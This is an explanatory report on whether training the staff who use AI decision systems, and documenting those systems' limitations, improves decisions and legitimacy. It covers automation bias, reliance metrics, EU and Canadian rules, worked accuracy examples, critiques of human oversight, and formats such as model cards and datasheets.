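# Training the Users of AI Decision Systems and Documenting Their Limitations: Effects on Decisions and Legitimacy

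## What the two measures are and what they are supposed to achieve

An AI decision system is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation for use in a decision about a person or a case. Public agencies, hospitals, courts and employers use these systems. Organisations that adopt one commonly promise to train the staff who will use it and to document its known weaknesses. The expectation behind both safeguards is that people who know how a system fails will notice when it does.

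Suppose a caseworker at a child-protection agency receives a telephone report about a family, and the screen shows a risk score of 8 out of 10. The caseworker took a half-day course on the tool some months ago. The agency's intranet also has a two-page document on the tool's weaknesses, which warns that scores are unreliable for families who moved to the area recently because the agency has few records on them. The course could change how much weight the caseworker gives to scores in general, while the document could identify cases where a score deserves less weight than usual. For either to improve this decision, the caseworker must remember the warning, realise that this family moved recently, know something relevant that is missing from the tool's data, and have the time and authority to depart from the score. A course and a document can help the caseworker remember the warning and recognise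 that it applies, but they cannot provide the time or authority to act on it.

### Kinds of training

Like a physician, judge or investigator, the caseworker is a domain expert, someone trained in the field of the decision who uses the system but did not build it. Organisations count on the expert to recognise a wrong score. The expert usually lacks knowledge of the software, and "training" can mean quite different ways of providing it.

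AI literacy training teaches how AI systems in general work and fail. A caseworker might learn that models extrapolate from past records and that a precise-looking number can be wrong. Onboarding covers one particular system, including its strengths and weaknesses. The caseworker might learn what a score of 8 out of 10 means, which records are used to calculate it, and which families the tool tends to misjudge. Failure exposure shows users real or staged errors by the system. The caseworker might score twenty old cases with the tool's help and then learn that four of the tool's scores were badly wrong.

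A half-day course could contain any mixture of these, so we learn little from being told that staff "received training". Official guidance tends towards the more general kinds of training. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator, outlines three stages: basic concepts and risks for the whole organisation, then the technical aspects and specific risks of the AI in use, then role-specific teaching. The second and third stages come close to onboarding. The outline suggests use cases or role play for teaching about risks, but does not list practice on a system's own errors.

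### Readers of the documentation

The two-page document in the example is a limitation statement, a written account of where, for whom or under what conditions a system performs badly or should not be used. Such statements appear in several types of document. A model card is a short structured document on a model's intended use, test results and limitations. A system card covers the whole deployed system, including the model and its safeguards. A supplier gives instructions for use to the organisation that deploys the system.

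The usefulness of a limitation statement depends as much on who reads it as on what it contains. The deploying organisation needs it to decide whether to buy the tool, which cases to use it on and what to monitor. A manager can act on an error rate for an entire group of families, but the expert handling a case has to decide about one family, perhaps in ten minutes, and needs to know whether that case is one of the exceptions. The affected person or the public may want grounds to contest a decision or to judge whether the agency should use the tool at all. A document that serves the organisation well can be useless to the other two audiences, and a statement that stays in the procurement office cannot change how experts decide cases.

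### Following advice and overriding it

Both safeguards are mainly meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the caseworker opens an intrusive investigation into a safe family because the score was high. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the caseworker closes the file on a child in danger because the score was low.

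Automation bias is a tendency in the person, and whether it did harm in a given case depends on whether the advice was right. The person can follow or reject the advice, and the advice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The expert follows the advice | The expert overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

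Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Commission errors (acting on wrong advice) and omission errors (failing to act because the system gave no warning) are both forms of over-reliance, since a low score is in effect advice not to act. Policy documents pay less attention to under-reliance, but it does just as much harm when a user dismisses a correct warning that a child is in danger.

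Counting how often people agree with a system does not reveal which cell they are in. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a stricter method that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed. Participants first give their own answer, then see the advice, then answer again. Only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ are counted, because when the two already agree nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement. The method yields two measures:

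- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Each runs from 0 to 1, and a perfectly discerning user would score 1 on both.

An invented example shows why two numbers are necessary. Suppose a caseworker and the tool each make a yes-or-no judgement on 100 families and initially disagree on 30. The tool is right in 20 of these cases and the caseworker in 10. After seeing the tool's advice, the caseworker switches in 15 of the 20 and holds firm in 4 of the 10. Relative AI reliance is therefore 0.75 and relative self-reliance is 0.4. The caseworker ends up with the right answer in 19 of the 30 disputed cases, one fewer than if they had always followed the tool,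 despite catching four of its errors.

So this caseworker and this tool fall short of complementarity, which means doing better together than either would alone. The example also shows that accuracy and appropriate reliance do not always go together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, notes that users who accept everything from a highly accurate system may perform well but are only complying with it.

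Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, whereas reliance is behaviour. A person may distrust a tool but have to use it, or trust it and never check it. An agency that evaluates its half-day course by asking participants how confident they now feel has not measured whether they can tell a good score from a bad one. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, but 20 of them used novices, so most of this evidence concerns people unlike the caseworker.

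### Better decisions and legitimate decisions

Decision quality is how often, and how badly, decisions go wrong. Researchers measure it by comparing decisions with a correct answer, overall and for separate groups of people. This is fairly easy in an experiment where the researcher already knows the diagnosis, but much harder in child protection, where the correct answer may never be known and the decision itself changes what happens next. If the agency removes a child from home, nobody observes what would have happened had the child stayed.

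Perceived legitimacy is how far people regard a decision, and the body that made it, as rightful and worth accepting. Researchers can measure it with surveys, often by showing groups different descriptions of the same decision and comparing their ratings of fairness, trust and willingness to accept the outcome. Complaints and appeals are a rougher measure, because people who do not know they can appeal may stay silent even when they reject the decision.

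Rightful legitimacy concerns whether a decision is in fact rightful, which an opinion poll cannot settle. Courts, auditors and ombudsmen assess it against standards. They ask whether the agency had legal authority, whether it followed a fair procedure, and whether the family could learn the reasons and challenge them. These standards are partly contested, and they vary with the stakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, for instance, defines procedural fairness as a principle that demands more of an authority the more a decision affects a person's rights and interests.

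Perceived legitimacy and the justification for it can move in opposite directions. News that all caseworkers have completed a course may reassure the public even if the course changed no decisions. A frank statement of a system's limitations may lower public confidence while giving families better grounds for appeal. Whether an organisation carried out a measure, whether decisions improved and whether legitimacy increased therefore each need separate evidence.

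### Who must train and document

European law addresses both measures, but as of December 2026 most of the relevant duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, made important changes to the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sorts AI systems by risk.

The duty that does apply is Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers organisations that supply AI systems ("providers") and those that use them ("deployers"), whatever the level of risk. Its earlier wording, which the European Commission published as *Article 4*, required them to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of literacy among staff. Under the amended article, they must take measures to support the development of literacy but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had proposed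 to lift the duty from organisations altogether, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in the softer form. The case for lifting it, given in a draft recital in a Council of the EU document, was that a uniform obligation was ineffective and burdened smaller firms in particular.

The remaining duty is to make an effort. The Bundesnetzagentur reads it as requiring neither a standard course nor a certificate, and advises organisations to record what they taught, for how long and to whom. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results. Even under the stricter wording, the European Commission had said in its published questions and answers that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew.

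The European Commission's consolidated text sets out more specific duties for high-risk systems. The provider must give the deploying organisation instructions for use that include the system's limitations of performance (Article 13). It must also deliver the system in such a way that the individuals who oversee it can understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output (Article 14). Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26). For many high-risk systems that help to decide about people, deployers must also tell those people that such a system is in use, but this notice need not state the system's limitations.

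The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the division of labour is unbalanced because the Act focuses on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. This objection fits the caseworker's situation well. A supplier can warn against over-reliance, but the agency sets the caseload, and an overloaded caseworker has little opportunity to act on the warning.

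Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one as published. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities.

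Canada's federal government has had binding rules for longer. Its directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when software only shows a score to an officer who makes the final decision. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, so it does not cover a provincial child-protection agency.

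The Canadian training duty is closer to onboarding than to AI literacy, since employees must learn enough about the design and function of the particular system to review, explain and oversee it. In the 2023 text, the requirements increase with the decision's likely impact. Level I requires nothing, Level II requires documentation on the system's design and functionality, Level III adds mandatory courses, and Level IV requires recurring courses and a means to verify that staff completed them. Even Level IV therefore verifies only that staff completed the courses, which does not show that their decisions improved. These details may have changed, since GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a government wiki page, listed late spring 2025 as the planned publication date for the outcome of a fourth review.

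In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It directed agencies to adequately train the people who operate "high-impact" AI systems and to complete a written impact assessment before deploying them, and it gave agencies a year to put these practices in place. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

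## The theory: when training or a written warning can improve a decision

A warning about an AI decision system can affect a decision even if the caseworker never reads it. A developer who has to write the warning may fix the fault instead, and a purchaser who reads it may choose another tool. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) sorts such possibilities into four "theories of change", or accounts of how a document might lead to better outcomes. Winecoff and Bogen, researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and 22 empirical studies.

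### Four routes from a document to a better outcome

Training or a written warning can improve a decision most directly by informing the user. A document can describe what the developers built the system for, whose records they trained it on and how they tested it, so a reader can notice when a planned use does not fit. For example, a child-protection agency in a fast-growing city might learn, before buying a system, that its developers had few records on families who had recently moved.

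Documents can also help teams talk to one another. No single group oversees every stage of a system's development, and people with different training need a common starting point. The studies in the review suggest that many practitioners skim a document and then ask for a meeting. This works less well when an agency has bought its tool from an outside company, because the agency's staff often have no way to question the developers.

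Third, documentation may prompt ethical reflection in both the people who write it and those who read it, since many templates ask about privacy, bias and harm to marginalised groups. In an experiment by Boyd that Winecoff and Bogen cite, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan.

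Finally, documentation may improve development. Developers who must justify their choices in writing may choose more carefully or find faults before release, when they are easier to fix. Their records also help auditors, who cannot work out how a team developed a system just by inspecting the finished software.

All four routes are plausible, but Winecoff and Bogen describe the evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes as limited. In the report edition of their review, they call the support "mixed" and count 21 empirical studies. The table in their paper also lists 21, although the text gives 22. They classify eleven of the 21 as tests of practitioners in a controlled setting, seven as studies of practitioners' methods in their own workplaces, and three as studies of published documents only.

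None of these studies measured whether end users made better decisions about cases. The closest ones concern people who build, choose or assess AI, unlike a caseworker, who uses it to make decisions about a family. Crisan and colleagues had non-technical practitioners use documentation to judge a model's risks, and a significant proportion could not identify the model's basic purpose. Shen and colleagues studied Wikipedia communities and found that writing documentation together led to more informed decisions about the design and deployment of AI.

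Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance and did not search exhaustively, so such studies may exist outside their sample. Cabrera and colleagues, for instance, tested what happens when users learn where a system fails. But the review gives no reason to assume that a limitation statement improves expert readers' decisions. Whether it could depends on a few quantities, which a simple formula combines.

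### A formula for the accuracy of expert and AI together

Divide the cases into groups, such as families who moved recently and families who did not. The accuracy of the expert and the AI as a team is the sum, over all groups, of:

> share of cases × [follow rate × AI accuracy + (1 − follow rate) × expert accuracy]

The follow rate is the share of the group's cases in which the expert adopts the AI's answer. In the rest, the expert overrides the AI, which here means deciding the case on their own judgement. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of all cases. Within it, the AI is right 70% of the time, the expert would be right 80% of the time, and the expert follows the AI in half the cases. The group then contributes 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 to the team's accuracy, out of a possible 0.2.

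The formula assumes that, within a group, users are as likely to override correct advice as incorrect advice. The caseworker may know that scores for recently moved families are unreliable, but cannot tell which of those scores are wrong.

Real users do somewhat better than that. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting deepfakes. Its formula has separate follow rates for right and wrong advice, and reduces to the one above when the two rates are equal. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong.

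People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to benefit much from it. On average, out of every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21 and wrongly disagreed in 13. At the measured rates, people got between 17 and 18 of those 34 cases right. They would have got 21 right by always following the AI and 13 by never following it. The data mix dermatologists and endoscopists with online crowd workers, so the rates for a particular profession could be quite different.

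### The conditions for a warning to help

A warning can only change the follow rates, because it makes neither the AI nor the expert more accurate. Subtracting the team's accuracy before the warning from its accuracy afterwards gives a sum in which each group contributes:

> share of cases × fall in the follow rate × (expert accuracy − AI accuracy)

The total can be positive only if the reader recognises cases that belong to the weak group. If the caseworker cannot see from the file that a family moved recently, the follow rate for those families does not change and the warning has no effect.

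The expert must also be more accurate than the AI in that group. A limitation statement that reports poor AI performance does not show that the expert is, because the cases may be hard for everyone. For example, an agency with few records on a family can give little information to either the AI or the caseworker.

The caution must also not spread to other cases. Where the AI is more accurate than the expert, following it less often reduces the team's accuracy, and these cases usually far outnumber the ones in the warning. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) shows that caution can spread in this way. Its experiment compared different roles for an AI that assists a decision, including a devil's advocate that argues against the user. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. This design differs from a written warning, but it was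 also meant to make users more critical.

The formula also leaves out the expert's time. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) includes it in a closely related calculation, which adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts β for a mistake and λ for the work of solving a case oneself. Overriding the AI is therefore worthwhile only if the expert's accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than λ/(1 + β). If a mistake subtracts as much as a right answer adds (β = 1) and λ is 0.3, the expert's lead must be more than 15 percentage points. In child protection, where mistakes are very harmful, a much smaller lead would justify the work.

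### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 95% of a strong group of 800 cases and in 70% of a weak group of 200. The expert's own judgment is right in 80% of the cases in each group, but without a warning the expert always follows the AI.

| | Correct in the strong group (of 800) | Correct in the weak group (of 200) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert decides alone | 640 | 160 | 800 |
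| Expert always follows the AI | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Expert uses the warning perfectly | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| Expert recognises half of the weak group and mistakes a tenth of the strong group for it | 748 | 150 | 898 |
| Expert overrides throughout the weak group but is only 65% right there | 760 | 130 | 890 |
| Expert overrides a random tenth of all cases | 748 | 142 | 890 |

Even perfect use of the warning adds only 20 correct decisions, because the expert is just 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI in a group of 200.

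An expert can also easily lose this gain by overriding the wrong cases. An expert who recognises half of the weak group overrides 100 of its cases and gains 10 correct decisions. If the same expert mistakes 80 strong cases for weak ones, each of those overrides loses 0.15 of a correct decision on average, or 12 in all. The total is then 898 correct decisions, two fewer than with no warning, even though most of the cases the expert overrode were in the weak group.

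More generally, the warning helps here only if the share of the strong group that the expert wrongly overrides is less than a sixth of the share of the weak group that the expert recognises. An expert who spots every weak case can wrongly override up to about 133 of the 800 strong ones before the warning stops helping, while one who spots half can override only about 66. This standard is hard to meet if the warning uses a vague phrase such as "complex family circumstances", which could describe most of a caseworker's files. "Moved into the county within the past 12 months" would be much easier to apply.

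In the row where the expert is right on only 65% of the weak group, the expert recognises every case in that group and follows the warning exactly. The team still loses 10 correct decisions, because the expert is less accurate than the AI even where the AI is weak. To rule this out, an agency has to test both the AI and its experts on the same kinds of case.

The last row could represent a course that makes staff a little more sceptical of everything. AI literacy training carries this risk because it teaches that AI systems fail without teaching where the system in use fails. Onboarding and failure exposure at least aim to help staff recognise when the system is wrong, which is what improves decisions in the example. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) lets an evaluation measure the two effects separately. It distinguishes the loss from following the AI too often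 or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell which cases to follow it in. General scepticism can reduce only the loss from following the AI too often, and it makes decisions worse if staff already follow it too rarely.

Suppose the expert in the example followed right and wrong advice at the rates Berger and colleagues measured, and made errors independently of the AI. The team would then get about 845 cases right, 55 fewer than if the expert always followed the AI's advice. The whole shortfall comes from the strong group, where the expert rejects too much good advice. Such an expert would benefit more from learning where the AI is reliable than from another warning.

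Getting better at judging individual scores would improve the team's decisions far more than any warning about groups. If the expert could always tell which of two conflicting answers was right, the team would reach 980, again assuming independent errors. The maximum is lower if the expert and the AI tend to misjudge the same families, because when both are wrong, the expert has no right answer to choose. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) therefore includes the correlation between human and AI errors in its formal conditions for complementarity.

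The example also shows what Winecoff and Bogen's other routes could achieve. If writing the warning led the developers to raise the AI's accuracy in the weak group from 70% to 80%, the total would be 920 even if the expert still followed every score. The agency could reach the same figure by having the software withhold scores for recently moved families, if its records identified them. Neither measure requires caseworkers to remember a written warning under time pressure.

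### Seeing a weakness without the power to change it

The argument so far assumes that an expert who recognises a weak case is free to act on it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the broader belief that being able to see a system means being able to govern it. They trace the history of this belief and set out ten limitations of transparency, several of which apply directly to limitation statements.

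Disclosure changes nothing unless some person or body can understand the information and has the power to act on it. If bad practice continues after exposure, the public may become more cynical. Disclosure also puts the burden on individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out why it matters. In the running example, this burden falls on a caseworker with perhaps ten minutes per family, or on a parent who has never heard of the tool.

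Ananny and Crawford also argue that seeing a system is different from understanding it. In their view, people learn how a complex system behaves by interacting with it, while a description captures only one moment of a system that may keep changing. If they are right about learning, users should learn more from practice on a system's real errors than from reading about them. Their argument rests on theory and historical cases, and they did not test users.

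Limitation statements can still be useful even if this objection is right. Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing a system's inner workings can provide insight and prompt further investigation, but they reject the inference that a visible system is therefore accountable. An agency can answer the objection by giving someone the power to act on each warning, for example by naming a manager who must suspend the tool for a group of families when its error rate passes a set level. If the agency only posts the warning on its intranet, the objection still holds.

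### Oversight that people cannot perform

Ben Green's critique is harder to answer, because it applies even when the reviewer has formal authority. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that people are unable to perform the oversight assigned to them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty and controversial tools without dealing with the faults. Officials gain a false sense of security, while vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green does not think training can fully solve the problem, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review of laboratory studies gives that view some support.

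The claim about ability fits the formula, because it means that experts recognise too few bad scores or distrust too many good ones. The claim about legitimacy is different, because Green is asking whether the agency should have adopted the tool at all. An evaluation of a warning does not normally test this, since it compares experts who received the warning with experts who did not, and both groups use the tool.

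Suppose instead that the AI is right in only 75% of the 800 cases and 50% of the 200. Always following it gives 700 correct decisions, and perfect use of a warning about the weak group raises this to 760. Evaluators who compared only these two figures would judge the warning a success. But the experts would have got 800 of the 1,000 cases right without the tool. If the promise of trained and well-informed staff persuaded the agency to buy it, the safeguard contributed to 40 additional mistakes.

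Existing rules do little to prevent this. According to an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, most substantive oversight requirements call for examining the algorithm's predictions as if the decision were fully automated, even though the same policies insist on a human decision-maker. In Washington State's law on facial recognition, "meaningful human review" essentially means that a person has the authority to alter the decision, but a reviewer with that authority may still be no better than chance at knowing when to use it.

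### Replies to the critique, and designs that require proof

One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which organisations can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A caseworker, for example, must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the tool and the family, be in a fit state to act on that knowledge, and want to prevent harm. Training and limitation statements mainly improve epistemic access, so they do little to help a caseworker who is exhausted or whose manager judges them by how many files they close.

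On this account, poor oversight in one agency does not prove that people can never oversee well. The reply is partly convincing, but it also supports much of Green's argument, since an agency that offers only a course and a document has met at most one of the four conditions.

Another reply is to give the task to someone else. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer can be a domain expert or an oversight expert trained to detect AI failures. An oversight expert who examined hundreds of scores might notice that the tool misjudges families that have recently moved, a pattern that a caseworker with a few such cases a year would probably miss. The agency could then change the tool or withhold its scores.

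The work should be judged by its effect, whoever does it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework developed from a cross-disciplinary seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines effective human oversight as reducing the occurrence and severity of harm. It counts risks introduced by human intervention as well as those from the AI. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the expert in the 898 row fails this standard. The expert corrects some of the AI's errors, but the additional mistakes in the strong group outweigh those corrections.

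Green would make evidence of this kind a condition of adopting a tool. He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in the decision and show that empirical evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool.

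To meet Green's first requirement, an agency would need at least the quantities in the formula. It could take old cases with known outcomes, have some caseworkers decide them alone and others decide them with the tool and the warning, and compare the results for each group of families. The comparison with caseworkers working alone is essential because it would have revealed the harm done by the tool that reduced correct decisions from 800 to 760.

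Such a trial could also include designs that do not ask experts to judge the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues favour one in which a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie when they disagree. When they simulated this design with existing judgements from ten datasets, it was more accurate in every dataset than giving people the AI's advice, with an overall gain of 4.45 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

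The arrangement does worse in the cases that limitation statements cover, where the AI is wrong. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of such cases. The arrangement did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the AI is usually wrong for a particular group, an agency might do better not to use it for that group at all.

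Green's requirement is hardest to meet in work like child protection, where the agency often never learns the right answer and the old cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. An agency could have a panel of senior caseworkers judge the cases instead, but the trial would then measure agreement with the panel, which may miss the same things as the caseworkers it is judging. Strictly applied, the requirement would keep AI decision systems out of some of the areas where agencies most want to use them. Supporters of Green's proposal may think this is the correct result, while an agency could answer that its unaided caseworkers have never been held to the same standard.

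## How a limitations document is structured

The warning on the caseworker's intranet, that scores are unreliable for families who moved to the area recently, is hard to apply. "Recently" could mean two months or two years, and "unreliable" could mean too high, too low or erratic. Many templates exist for writing a better warning, but they differ in who fills them in and for whom, and few ask for everything a caseworker would need.

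### What a usable limitation statement contains

A statement that a reader can act on has six parts:

- the condition under which the system performs badly, in terms the reader can check ("moved into the county within the past 12 months")
- the group of people affected, and the direction of the errors
- the size of the error, as a number out of a stated total, next to the figure for other cases
- how the supplier measured it, including the data, the settings and who ran the test
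- what the reader should do on meeting such a case
- the date of the test and the version of the system

The stated total, or denominator, matters because one tool has several error rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reported families have a child in danger. A tool flags 40 of those 50 families and 95 of the 950 safe ones.

| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate: share of children in danger whom the tool misses | 10 of 50 | 20% |
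| False positive rate: share of safe families that the tool flags | 95 of 950 | 10% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged families that are safe | 95 of 135 | 70% |
| False omission rate: share of unflagged families with a child in danger | 10 of 865 | 1.2% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 10% for a system whose flags are wrong 70% of the time, and a caseworker looking at a flagged family needs to know the second figure. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the model card, recommends listing the false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized.

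Published warnings often lack most of the six parts. Microsoft's Face API, for example, is a service that other companies build into their software to detect and compare faces. Its *Transparency Note* states that the service "has not been heavily tested" on people under 18 or over 65, and recommends that users thoroughly evaluate error rates where these age groups predominate. A care home could take this as a reason to run its own tests before buying. But if a receptionist's screen reports that a resident's face does not match, the note does not explain how common this error is or what the receptionist should do next.

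Here is how the warning about older people might look with all six parts. The findings, figures, version and date are invented for illustration.

> The system often fails to recognise people over 65 whose enrolled photo is more than ten years old. At the default threshold of 0.5, it rejected 120 of 2,000 genuine pairs of photos in this group (6%; 95% confidence interval 5% to 7%), compared with 20 of 2,000 (1%) for people aged 18 to 65 with equally old photos. An outside laboratory ran the test on front-facing photos taken indoors. If the system rejects someone over 65, check their identity document by hand, and do not record the failed match as suspected fraud. Then take a new photo. These results are for version 4.2, tested in March 2026, and may not hold for later versions. (Illustrative figures.)

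The receptionist can read the resident's age and the date of the photo from the record. The 1% figure shows that old photos alone do not explain the problem. The test used only genuine pairs, meaning two photos of the same person, so the statement covers only wrongful rejections. Wrongful matches would need a separate statement.

Microsoft could write this only if it had the results. A supplier that has barely tested a group can still report how many pairs it tested. Suppose a test included 40 genuine pairs from people over 65 and the system matched all of them. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 7%, the upper 95% limit (1 − 0.05^(1/40)). The care home would learn much more from "We tested 40 pairs, which is too few to rule out an error rate of 7%" than from "not heavily tested".

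A vague warning can also do damage, and can be worse than none if it leads experts to override good advice. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a scorecard for dataset documentation that awards 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. That ranking is reasonable for a statement of purpose but would not always suit a warning.

### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

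Three formats from 2018 set the pattern for most later ones. One documents a dataset, another documents a model trained on a dataset, and the broadest documents a service that may contain several models.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the datasheet from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Dataset creators answer questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The main readers are developers deciding whether to use the data. Limitations appear mostly under composition, where the creators explain whether the sample is representative and what information is missing, and under uses, where they list tasks the dataset should not be used for.

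For the child-protection tool, a reader would learn from the composition answers that the agency holds few records on recently moved families. Those answers could reveal the cause of the weakness but not its size, which depends on the model the developers later train. Even so, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations add no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet.

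When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in one section. The researchers removed that section and spread such questions across the stages of the work. They also reworded questions so that they could not be answered with just yes or no.

A model card is shorter, at one or two pages, and the model's developers write it. Mitchell and colleagues hoped for a wide readership, from engineers and purchasers to affected individuals who might use a card to seek a remedy. The card has nine sections:

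- model details, such as the developer, date and version
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups, instruments and environments that may affect performance
- metrics, including any threshold for turning a score into a decision
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations
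- caveats and recommendations

Limitations appear in at least four of these. In the paper's sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, the developers rule out emotion detection under intended use. Under factors, they name race and skin type as probably relevant but report results only for gender and age, because the test data had no other suitable labels. The caveats further down mention this gap, but a reader of the factors section has to compare the two lists to notice it. The charts contain the worst result, a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups. Many of the older men the model labels as smiling are not smiling.

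Guidance on what to do about this is harder to find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest in the paper's text, but not in the sample card, that the model may be most useful where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, as in an application that picks out fun moments. The template has room for recommendations but no field for instructions to someone looking at one of the model's outputs. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a related concern that such documentation may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

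Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018) argued in *FactSheets* for documenting the whole service, because safe components can add up to an unsafe system and customers deal with the service without ever seeing the models inside it. They based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer reports its own tests of a product. The supplier answers questions about the service's purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the record of data, models and versions behind it). The researchers expected the reader to be a software developer who knows less about AI than the supplier.

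Known biases and performance on unfamiliar data come under safety, while unsuitable applications come under security. The researchers filled in a sample for a fictitious fingerprint service, which shows how complete answers can still mislead. The supplier reports that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labour. It reports no systematic differences when asked about fairness, but it had tested only its own employees and other office workers in the building, few of whom would have had the worn or cut fingertips that cause the problem. Suppliers may also answer "Proprietary", as this one does when asked how it monitors performance over time.

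Nobody checks these documents by default. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and recommend using it alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

### Cards for commercial products

Large suppliers have since developed their own formats. Microsoft writes its Transparency Notes for organisations that build systems on its services, and suggests that they share the notes with the people affected. The Face API note defines terms, explains each function, lists the approved commercial and government uses, and sets out uses to avoid or consider carefully. More of the limitations are on another page, *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*, where Microsoft recommends the service for people over 18 and adds that recognition can be especially difficult for children aged 13 and under.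 In the note, Microsoft only asks customers to "carefully consider" using the service in schools, so a school that reads just the note misses the clearer advice about age.

The second page also has a table of expected false positive rates at different thresholds. At the default threshold of 0.5 the rate is 1 in 100,000, but the table does not specify what the 100,000 counts. A security desk that searches for one unknown face among 10,000 enrolled people makes 10,000 comparisons. If the rate applies to each comparison and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or nearly 10% per search. The table describes recognition_03, although on the same page Microsoft mentions a recognition_04 and advises customers to use the latest models.

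Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced AI Service Cards in November 2022. AWS (2022) described them as a single place for customers to find intended uses, limitations, design choices and advice on deployment. Each card covers limitations in the same section as intended uses and gives more of them in its advice on deployment.

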